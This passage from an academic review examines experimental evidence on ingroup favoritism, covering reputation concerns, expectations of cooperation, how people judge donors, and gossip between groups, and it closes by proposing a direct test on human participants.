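Most of these results favor bounded generalized reciprocity. Favoritism was about twice as large when a person's outcome depended on the partner, which is when expectations matter. It was also larger when partners chose simultaneously and had to guess what the other would do than when they chose in turn, since the second to choose may already know. People also expected more cooperation from members of their own group (d = 0.41), and this gap was slightly larger than the gap in how much they themselves cooperated.

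The smaller effect in dictator games is harder to explain by expectations, because the recipient makes no choice for the dictator to anticipate. Some dictators may have been protecting their reputations, and others may have liked insiders more. The comparison between common and unilateral knowledge supports a role for reputation, but it averages across studies that differ in many ways, so it can't rule out that common knowledge also made people feel closer to their group.

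Balliet and colleagues also concluded that people discriminate by giving extra help to insiders, not by withholding help from outsiders. Researchers can tell these apart by including strangers who belong to neither group. That conclusion does not match the groupwise model well, because under stern judging, separate records leave help for insiders unchanged and only lower help for outsiders. The comparison is loose, though, since everyone in the model belongs to a group.

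### Whether concern for reputation stops at the group's edge

If people guard their reputations mainly among insiders, a reminder that others are watching should make them more generous to insiders but not to outsiders. Mifune, Hashimoto and Yamagishi found this pattern in 2010 when they showed participants a picture of watching eyes.

If people favor their own group for the sake of reputation, those who worry more about what others think of them should show more favoritism. Mifune and Yamagishi (2015), in *A test of the correlation between ingroup favoritism and fear of negative evaluation*, assigned 92 adults to minimal groups and had them play a prisoner's dilemma once with an insider and once with an outsider. Participants favored insiders only under common knowledge, and those who feared disapproval more showed more favoritism. Kajiwara, Myowa and Mifune (2022), in *Trait Negative Reputational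 Concerns Among In-Group Members and In-Group Favoritism*, found a similar link among 176 people when reputation was at stake, but their games were hypothetical.

Horita and Hamada (2024), in *Revisiting the bounded generalized reciprocity model*, repeated this kind of test with far more people, 394 in a dictator game and 429 in a prisoner's dilemma, and did not find the link. In both games, people favored insiders whether or not their partner knew their group, and fear of disapproval was unrelated to how they treated insiders. In the dictator game, people were more generous to outsiders who knew their group, which suggests that some cared what outsiders thought of them. This pattern did not appear in the prisoner's dilemma.

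The dictator result counts directly against reputation as the cause of favoritism. The prisoner's dilemma result is also a problem for the expectation part of the theory, because a partner who doesn't know a participant's group has no reason to treat her as an insider. Participants may have believed that members of their own group were more cooperative toward everyone, but the theory is only that insiders cooperate with one another.

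Romano and colleagues ran the most extensive tests of whether reputation matters beyond one's own group, with 2,814 people in five studies. Each study varied whether a participant's choice could affect how someone would treat them later, and which groups the people involved belonged to. The first four studies put every participant in a minimal group of "overestimators". The fifth used Republicans and Democrats and took place the day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Participants could give up to 100 lottery tickets to a partner or a common pool.

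| Participants | Game | What put reputation at stake | Average given with reputation at stake | Average given without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 619 | Dictator game | Future partners would see the choice | 34.6 | 28.0 |
| 607 | Contributions to a common pool | Future partners would see the choice | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| 613 | Dictator game | The partner could gossip to the next partner | 38.5 | 31.7 |
| 360 | Prisoner's dilemma | The partner could gossip to eight people, one of them the next partner | 43.6 | 32.1 |
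| 615 | Prisoner's dilemma, with political parties | The partner could gossip to the next partner | 45.4 | 40.7 |

In every study, people gave more when their reputation was at stake, and the size of this increase did not depend significantly on whether insiders or outsiders were involved. A study can miss a difference because it is too small, so the researchers also calculated how well the data fit each possibility. The results were about 7 to 50 times as likely if group made no difference to the effect of reputation as if it did.

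In the third study, the person who might gossip was always an insider, and the researchers varied only who would hear the gossip. Participants gave more when gossip could reach their next partner, whether that partner was an insider or an outsider. Their stated concern for reputation appeared to explain part of this increase, and this part was, if anything, larger when an outsider would hear. The fourth study again found that concern for reputation explained part of the increase for both groups, but the fifth did not.

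The participants did sometimes favor insiders. In the common-pool game, they gave 49.9 tickets to a pool shared with insiders, 47.9 to one shared with strangers of no known group and 46.2 to one shared with outsiders. They gave more to insiders and less to outsiders than to strangers, unlike the average pattern in the meta-analysis. In the political study, participants gave 45.8 to members of their own party and 40.1 to members of the other. Reputation and group membership each affected giving, but the effect of one did not depend on the other. Romano and colleagues suggest that people may have separate psychological mechanisms for managing a reputation and for dealing with groups.

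Their results have some weaknesses. The partners were fictitious, and the stakes in at least two of the studies were tiny. Each ticket gave a 0.01% chance of winning two dollars, so keeping all 100 was worth about two cents. More importantly, the researchers told participants that a future partner would learn of their choice. Bounded generalized reciprocity is partly about what people assume when nobody tells them who will find out. Someone who normally assumes that outsiders never hear about her might still behave well once she is told that they will.

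Imada, Mifune and Zibell examined that assumption in a 2024 experiment. They found that people expect both insiders and outsiders to be willing to gossip about how they treat insiders, which gives them reason to worry about their reputation with both. The finding also raises a question about the groupwise model, in which outsiders see every act but never share their judgments with the donor's group. People who expect outsiders to gossip may not expect that gossip to stay outside their own group, even if it does.

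Romano and colleagues also tested social identity theory. In their first two studies, they told some participants that they shared 95% of their lifestyle habits with other overestimators, and told the rest that they shared 45%. Those told 95% favored their group no more than the others did. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the treatment hardly changed how strongly people identified with their group. On a scale from 1 to 5, average identification was 2.3 among those told 95% and 2.0 among those told 45% in the first study, and 2.3 and 2.1 in the second. Even the participants told 95% did not feel very attached to their group, which was based on counting dots.

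### When favoritism appears in repeated games

Most of these experiments involve only one or a few decisions. If reputations or experience drive favoritism, it should change as people keep interacting. Dorrough and colleagues studied this with 168 people, mostly students, who played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma at laboratories in Bonn and Erfurt, with a different partner each round. Half the participants played with 10 people from their own city and university and then 10 from the other, and half did the reverse. A short video call at the start showed participants that the other laboratory was real.

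In each round, a player received 10 Taler, each worth 5 euro cents, and decided how many to give to the partner, who received double that amount. Before deciding, each player also guessed how much the partner would give, and afterwards learned the actual amount.

Across all rounds, players gave insiders 0.70 Taler more than outsiders in the first experiment and 1.01 more in the second. In round 1, the difference was only 0.05 Taler in the two experiments together, but by round 20 it was 1.65. Averaged over the whole game, it grew by 0.15 Taler per round.

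The gap between giving to insiders and outsiders grew mostly between rounds 10 and 11, when players switched groups, and showed no clear trend during the first 10 rounds or the last 10. In the first experiment, players gave insiders 1.25 Taler less than outsiders in round 10, a difference that could easily be chance, and 2.35 Taler more in round 11. The gap moved in the same direction in the second experiment, but the change was smaller and not statistically significant.

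Nakamura and Masuda's mechanism can't explain this, because players had no reputations. They did not know how their partner had behaved before, and the partner changed every round. If groups had kept separate records, the gap should have widened steadily as mistaken entries spread, with no jump when a player turned from one group to the other.

Learning from direct experience doesn't fit the data much better. When a partner gave one Taler less than expected, players lowered their expectation of the next partner by about 0.42 Talers, and when a partner gave one more, they raised it by about 0.24. But they made the same adjustments whether the partner came from their own group or the other. Montrey and Shultz's explanation, in which people can tell insiders apart but not outsiders, could not apply here because all partners were anonymous and nobody met the same one twice.

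The jump seems to have come from players comparing the two groups. Players who had spent 10 rounds with outsiders started again more hopefully when told they would now meet insiders. Players who moved from insiders to outsiders had less reason for optimism. Once the researchers controlled for players' expectations, the effect of changing groups was no longer significant. This supports the expectation part of bounded generalized reciprocity, although a sign of shared membership was not enough to raise cooperation in round 1.

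A need for comparison would also explain some differences between other studies. Romano and colleagues found no significant favoritism when they randomly assigned people to meet either insiders or outsiders in a prisoner's dilemma with minimal groups, but they did find it when the same person contributed to both an insider and an outsider pool. Comparison can't be the whole explanation, though, because participants favored their own political party even though each met members of only one party.

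Dorrough and colleagues' results need confirmation. Players within a session affected one another, so the two experiments provide only seven independent observations, and the jump did not clearly recur in the larger experiment.

### Which parts of the theory hold

The evidence that people protect their reputation mainly among insiders is mixed. The study with watching eyes and the two correlations with fear of disapproval support this idea. Horita and Hamada's larger studies did not reproduce the correlation, and Romano and colleagues found that people respond to reputation across group lines. Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, cite several further experiments by Imada and others in which people cooperated more with both insiders and outsiders when their reputation was at stake. People cooperate for the sake of reputation, but this does not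 seem to be the main reason they cooperate more with insiders.

The evidence that people expect more from insiders is stronger. Tateishi and Imada describe it as consistent, and the meta-analysis found a clear gap in expectations. In *Cooperation and crossed categorization in a minimal group context*, Imada, Ito and colleagues (2024) sorted people into groups in two ways at once, so that a partner could share both of a participant's groups, one or neither. Participants cooperated more with partners who shared more of their groups, and expectations explained part of this.

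Measured expectations can mislead, though, because people who have decided to be generous to someone may then say that they expect generosity in return. Locksley and colleagues' experiment is more convincing because they changed what participants believed about how the groups had treated them, and the favoritism disappeared. However, Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues, in *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game*, still call the role of expected cooperation elusive. They studied a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates too.

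Expectations also don't explain all favoritism. People favored insiders in dictator games, where they could expect nothing in return, and the students tested by Everett and colleagues did so in private. They may have preferred insiders, or they may have acted on a habit from daily life, where insiders often do return help. It is hard to tell these explanations apart using dictator games with minimal groups, because both would lead people to divide the money in the same way.

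## Whether people judge and share reputations as the models assume

Bounded generalized reciprocity is mainly a theory about donors. Nakamura and Masuda's mechanism also depends on observers who judge a donor's act partly by the recipient's reputation, apply the same standard to insiders and outsiders, and share their judgments only within their own group. Experimenters have tested all of these assumptions, though mostly in separate studies and for other purposes.

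### Whether it matters whom a donor refused

Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, found that when people judged a refusal to help, they paid little attention to the reputation of the person refused. Twenty-three groups of seven played a helping game for 16 rounds, and the researchers had secretly told one player in each group to refuse everyone. Refusing this person would harm a player's reputation under image scoring but not under simple standing. Later donors refused players who had refused this person almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than simple standing predicts. Those players were also more generous to everyone else, which would make little sense if they expected others to excuse the refusal.

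Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, suggests a reason. To decide whether a refusal was justified, a player has to know whether the person refused had behaved badly, which may depend on whether an earlier refusal was justified, and so on back through the game. If the player doesn't know about one of these acts, the question may be impossible to answer, whereas a running total of helpful and unhelpful acts hardly changes if a few are missing.

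Observers in the models don't face this problem, because every recipient has a label that sums up their past behavior. Gossip often supplies such a label in real life, as when someone says a colleague never helps anyone. The 2001 result may therefore reflect the limits of memory more than the rule people would use if they knew who was good.

Experiments that display a recipient's history have usually found that some people care about its context, such as how the recipient's earlier partners had behaved. In one of several that Tateishi and Imada review, Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005) found that 192 participants helped most often when they could see both what recipients had done and how those partners had behaved. Participants who had refused to help selfish people received more help than those who had refused helpful people. Milinski's review describes these results as similar to his own,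 so specialists disagree about how to interpret them. In another experiment, Ule and colleagues (2009) sorted 140 participants by strategy and found that about twice as many considered only a recipient's acts as also considered the context.

In *Reputation-based cooperation* (Swakman, Molleman and colleagues, 2016), 160 participants played 100 rounds in groups of ten. Helping lowered the donor's earnings by 200 points and raised the recipient's by 250. Donors saw the recipient's last three decisions, and in most groups they could also request background on one of them. Refusals were the subject of 62.5% of requests when the background was free and 87.5% when each request took 5 points from the donor. Donors tended to help recipients who had refused selfish people and to refuse those who had refused helpful people. Background on an act of help had a weaker effect in the same direction.

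The most common strategy was to consider only whether the recipient had helped. A substantial minority also considered the context, and all but one of them responded to the context of a refusal.

The background in this experiment was what the recipient had seen when he made his decision. Donors may have judged him by what he knew, as the empathetic observers described earlier do, or by their own opinion of the person he refused. Both methods lead to the same judgment when everyone draws on one accurate history, but not when groups keep separate records. In that case, judging the recipient by what he knew would greatly reduce the bias.

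Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence of selective inattention in reputation-based cooperation*, gave 152 participants free access to up to four facts about a recipient's last five rounds. When participants first learned that the recipient had helped someone, whether that person deserved help had no detectable effect on their decision. When they learned that the recipient had refused someone, they were less likely to help if that person had a good record. The evidence since 2001 therefore partly supports the assumption, since many people judge a refusal by who was refused, but few judge an act of help by who received it.

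### How people judge help for the undeserving

That asymmetry matters because the size of the ingroup bias depends mostly on how observers judge a donor who helps a bad recipient. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) reports three experiments on this question, each with 200 people in Japan. In the first, a restaurant worker asks a colleague to take over her night shift. The worker asking either always covers for others or often skips work for selfish reasons. The second experiment was about asking a neighbor for personal advice, and the third used a giving game. Participants rated the person who agreed or refused on three questions, for a total score from 3 to 15 with a midpoint of 9. The table gives the median scores.

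| What the donor did | Night shift | Advice | Giving game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Refused a good recipient | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Helped a bad recipient | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refused a bad recipient | 9 | 9 | 9 |

People rated help for a bad recipient almost as highly as help for a good one, so neither stern judging nor shunning describes the typical participant. Their ratings of justified refusals match none of the four standard rules. These ratings gathered around the middle of the scale, whereas a mix of participants using image scoring and simple standing would have produced one cluster at the bad end and another at the good end.

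A neutral rating could mean that people don't know what to think of a donor, or that they leave the donor's reputation as it was. *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* supports the second reading with an experiment in which reputations had three levels. Helping always raised a donor's reputation by one level and refusing generally lowered it by one, but refusing a bad recipient left it unchanged. This is essentially L1, the mild rule that did best in Murase and Hilbe's simulations.

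For people who judge this way, separate records should produce little favoritism, since L1 gives about the same small bias as simple standing.

Some people do lean towards stern judgment. In a 2008 study by Mashima and Takahashi, which Tateishi and Imada also review, 282 participants thought helping a bad recipient was more generous than helping a good one but less socially appropriate, and they were less willing to cooperate with someone who had helped a bad recipient. The results for the mixed rule showed that moderate sternness would hardly change the prediction.

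The error rate could change the bias more. None of these experiments estimated how often people misjudge or misremember what a donor did, and the 1% used in most of the examples is assumed for convenience. If observers got one act in ten wrong, the bias with two groups and θ = 0.6 would be about 0.10 under either L1 or simple standing.

### Whether insiders and outsiders face the same standard

Tateishi and Imada (2026) tested whether people judge by the same rule within their own group and outside it. They suspected that keeping track of recipients' reputations takes so much effort that people do it mainly for interactions within their own group. They recruited 604 people in Japan, asked them to choose between a Klee and a Kandinsky in each of 13 pairs of paintings, and grouped them by their actual preferences.

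Each participant then read 16 scenarios about a game in which a donor could give money to a recipient, who would receive triple the amount. The scenarios covered every combination of the donor's group, the recipient's group, the donor's choice and the recipient's reputation. A recipient with a good reputation had given in all five earlier rounds, and one with a bad reputation had never given. The researchers checked that participants understood the facts and corrected any mistakes. Participants then rated each donor from 0 (bad) to 100 (good).

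Donors who refused a good recipient scored about 16 points lower than those who refused a bad one, while donors who helped a good recipient scored only about 4 points higher than those who helped a bad one. The earlier experiments found the same asymmetry, and this sample is large enough to estimate it well.

When the donor had helped, participants gave the recipient's reputation about 6 points more weight if the donor and recipient were both insiders than if both were outsiders. Pairs with one insider and one outsider were no different from pairs of outsiders. When the donor had refused, group membership made no detectable difference to this weight. Participants also rated donors about 4 points higher when both people were insiders than when both were outsiders.

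The extra weight should do little to increase favoritism. Participants paid less attention to whom an outsider had helped, and in the earlier example both Bob and Ann were outsiders to the group 2 observer who condemned Bob for helping her. Participants paid the most attention when one insider helped another, but a discriminator hardly ever helps an insider whom her group regards as bad, because she consults the same record as the observer. If observers used stern judging between insiders and simple standing otherwise, the equations would give exactly the same bias as if observers always used simple standing. Stern judging between insiders would still discourage members who help everybody, who can invade under simple standing.

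The 4 extra points for insiders are a bigger problem for the model, because it assumes that people judge insiders and outsiders by the same standard. Participants had the same information about both groups, so different records can't explain the gap. The gap is small compared with the 16-point effect of refusing a good recipient. But as a rough comparison, if ratings translated directly into chances of being helped, it would be more than twice the 1.6-point gap that results from keeping separate records under simple standing with 1% errors.

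Another result gives reason to doubt that people base their help on their ratings at all. Tateishi and Imada asked participants whether they would give money to each donor if they met in the game. The odds of saying yes were about three times higher for a donor who had refused a good recipient than for one who had refused a bad one. This contradicts the same participants' ratings, and no standard assessment rule would predict it.

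Tateishi and Imada tentatively suggest that people who gave five times out of five seemed excessively generous, since earlier research found that people in Japan like extreme altruists less than moderate ones. Donors may also have benefited from association with a recipient who had a good record, because that record raised participants' willingness to give to donors who had helped, too. The question was hypothetical and involved no money, so the result may not hold up. If it does, it undermines the assumption that donors help the people they think well of.

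### Whether gossip stops at the group's border

Kessinger and colleagues, like other theorists, justify separate records by arguing that gossip travels more slowly between groups than within them, but the models assume that it never travels between groups.

Imada, Mifune and Zibell (2024), in *Group-bounded indirect reciprocity and intergroup gossip*, examined how willing people are to tell members of different groups about someone's behavior, and how willing they expect others to be. In one setting, Japanese adults joined groups based on their taste in paintings and imagined a generous or stingy act in a dictator game. In the other, students at one of two universities in Canterbury, England, imagined someone working hard or slacking off in a busy bar. Some participants imagined that an observer had seen their own act and estimated how willing the observer would be to tell members of each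 group. Others imagined seeing someone else's act and rated their own willingness to pass it on. The table gives the difference in points on seven-point scales.

| Who saw whose act | Painting groups | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| An insider saw the participant's act | Expected to tell insiders more (0.9) | Expected to tell insiders more (1.4 for good acts, 1.6 for bad) |
| An outsider saw the participant's act | Expected to tell outsiders more (0.5) | Expected to tell outsiders more about bad acts (1.0), no difference for good acts |
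| The participant saw an insider's act | Would rather tell insiders (0.8) | Would rather tell outsiders (0.4) |
| The participant saw an outsider's act | Would rather tell insiders (0.3) | Would rather tell insiders (0.9) |

People mostly expect gossip to stay within groups, as the models assume, but they expect this only as a tendency. Participants in the painting groups also expected outsiders to be more willing than insiders to gossip about them.

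The students' own preferences fit the model less well. A group forms its view of outsiders when its members talk to each other about them, so the last row is consistent with the model. But students were slightly more willing to tell outsiders than insiders about an insider's behavior, which would spread a group's judgments of its own members to the other group. Under stern judging, even a little of this sharing would greatly reduce the bias, as the earlier estimates for gossip between groups showed.

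People may be selective about what they tell outsiders. The student data come from a larger study of 1,038 people by Imada, Rullo and colleagues (2022), who found that people were more eager to pass on unusually good or bad behavior than ordinary behavior, whichever groups were involved, except that they were reluctant to tell outsiders about an insider's bad behavior. They told outsiders about insiders' good behavior partly to protect their group's image. Outsiders who believed such reports would think too well of the other group, which would reduce the bias but make selfish people harder to spot.

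In a 2020 experiment by Peters and Fonseca, which Imada and colleagues cite, gossip from insiders and outsiders had similar effects on trust unless the two groups were competing. The groupwise model's assumption that groups keep separate reputation records may therefore be most realistic for rival groups, even though the model includes no rivalry.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is thin. Estévez and Takács (2022) studied gossip between informal groups in a single organization and found that people passed on both praise and criticism more readily to members of their own group. Imada and colleagues caution that they all worked for the same employer, so the boundaries between their groups may have been unusually weak. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review, notes that informal groups often have ambiguous boundaries, which researchers approximate by looking for dense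 ties within a group and few ties outside it. The groupwise model assumes that everyone belongs to exactly one group and hears everything said there. In a real network, a few people with friends in both groups might pass on enough judgments to keep the groups roughly in agreement.

None of these studies compared what two groups believe about the same person. The mechanism depends on the groups disagreeing about that person, and people's willingness to gossip is only an indirect measure of that disagreement.

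### What a direct test on people would need

The experiment proposed earlier for artificial agents, with two secret halves and a separate record for each, would also work with people if participants got new names every round and learned only at the end whether anyone had helped them. Otherwise, they could reward or punish particular people.

To control for errors, a computer in the comparison condition could keep two records but reverse the same 5% of verdicts in both, so the records would be just as inaccurate but would always agree. Researchers could avoid deceiving participants about the quality of the information by telling everyone that about one entry in twenty is wrong.

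At first the computer should also act as the observer in each half and apply stern judging. This would test whether donors rely on the records enough to produce a gap, without depending on how people judge. Human donors follow reputations loosely. In the experiment by Swakman and colleagues, participants who responded only to a recipient's past acts helped 81% of recipients who had helped all three times and 4% of those who had refused every time. Some other participants ignored reputation.

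Suppose donors help 80% of people with a good entry and 20% of people with a bad one. After everyone has been a donor ten times, the model predicts that donors will help insiders about 13 percentage points more often than outsiders, compared with 37 points if they followed the records perfectly. Reliably detecting a 13-point gap would take a little over 400 late-round decisions if each were independent. Decisions within a session are not, so the experiment would need many separate sessions.

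Participants could then replace the computer as observers. Each would see what a donor did and the recipient's entry in the record kept by the observer's own half. In another condition, observers would also see the entry the donor had relied on, to test whether people excuse a donor who acted on different information. If people judge as mildly as they did in the scenario experiments, the gap would be small. Even perfect discriminators would produce a gap of only about 7 points under simple standing with 5% errors, so finding no gap would count against the model only if the experiment were very large.

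In the last few rounds, the researchers could name the halves and show donors the name of each recipient's half. The gap in helping before then would come from the records alone, and any sudden increase in the gap afterwards would show how much people add by openly favoring their own group.
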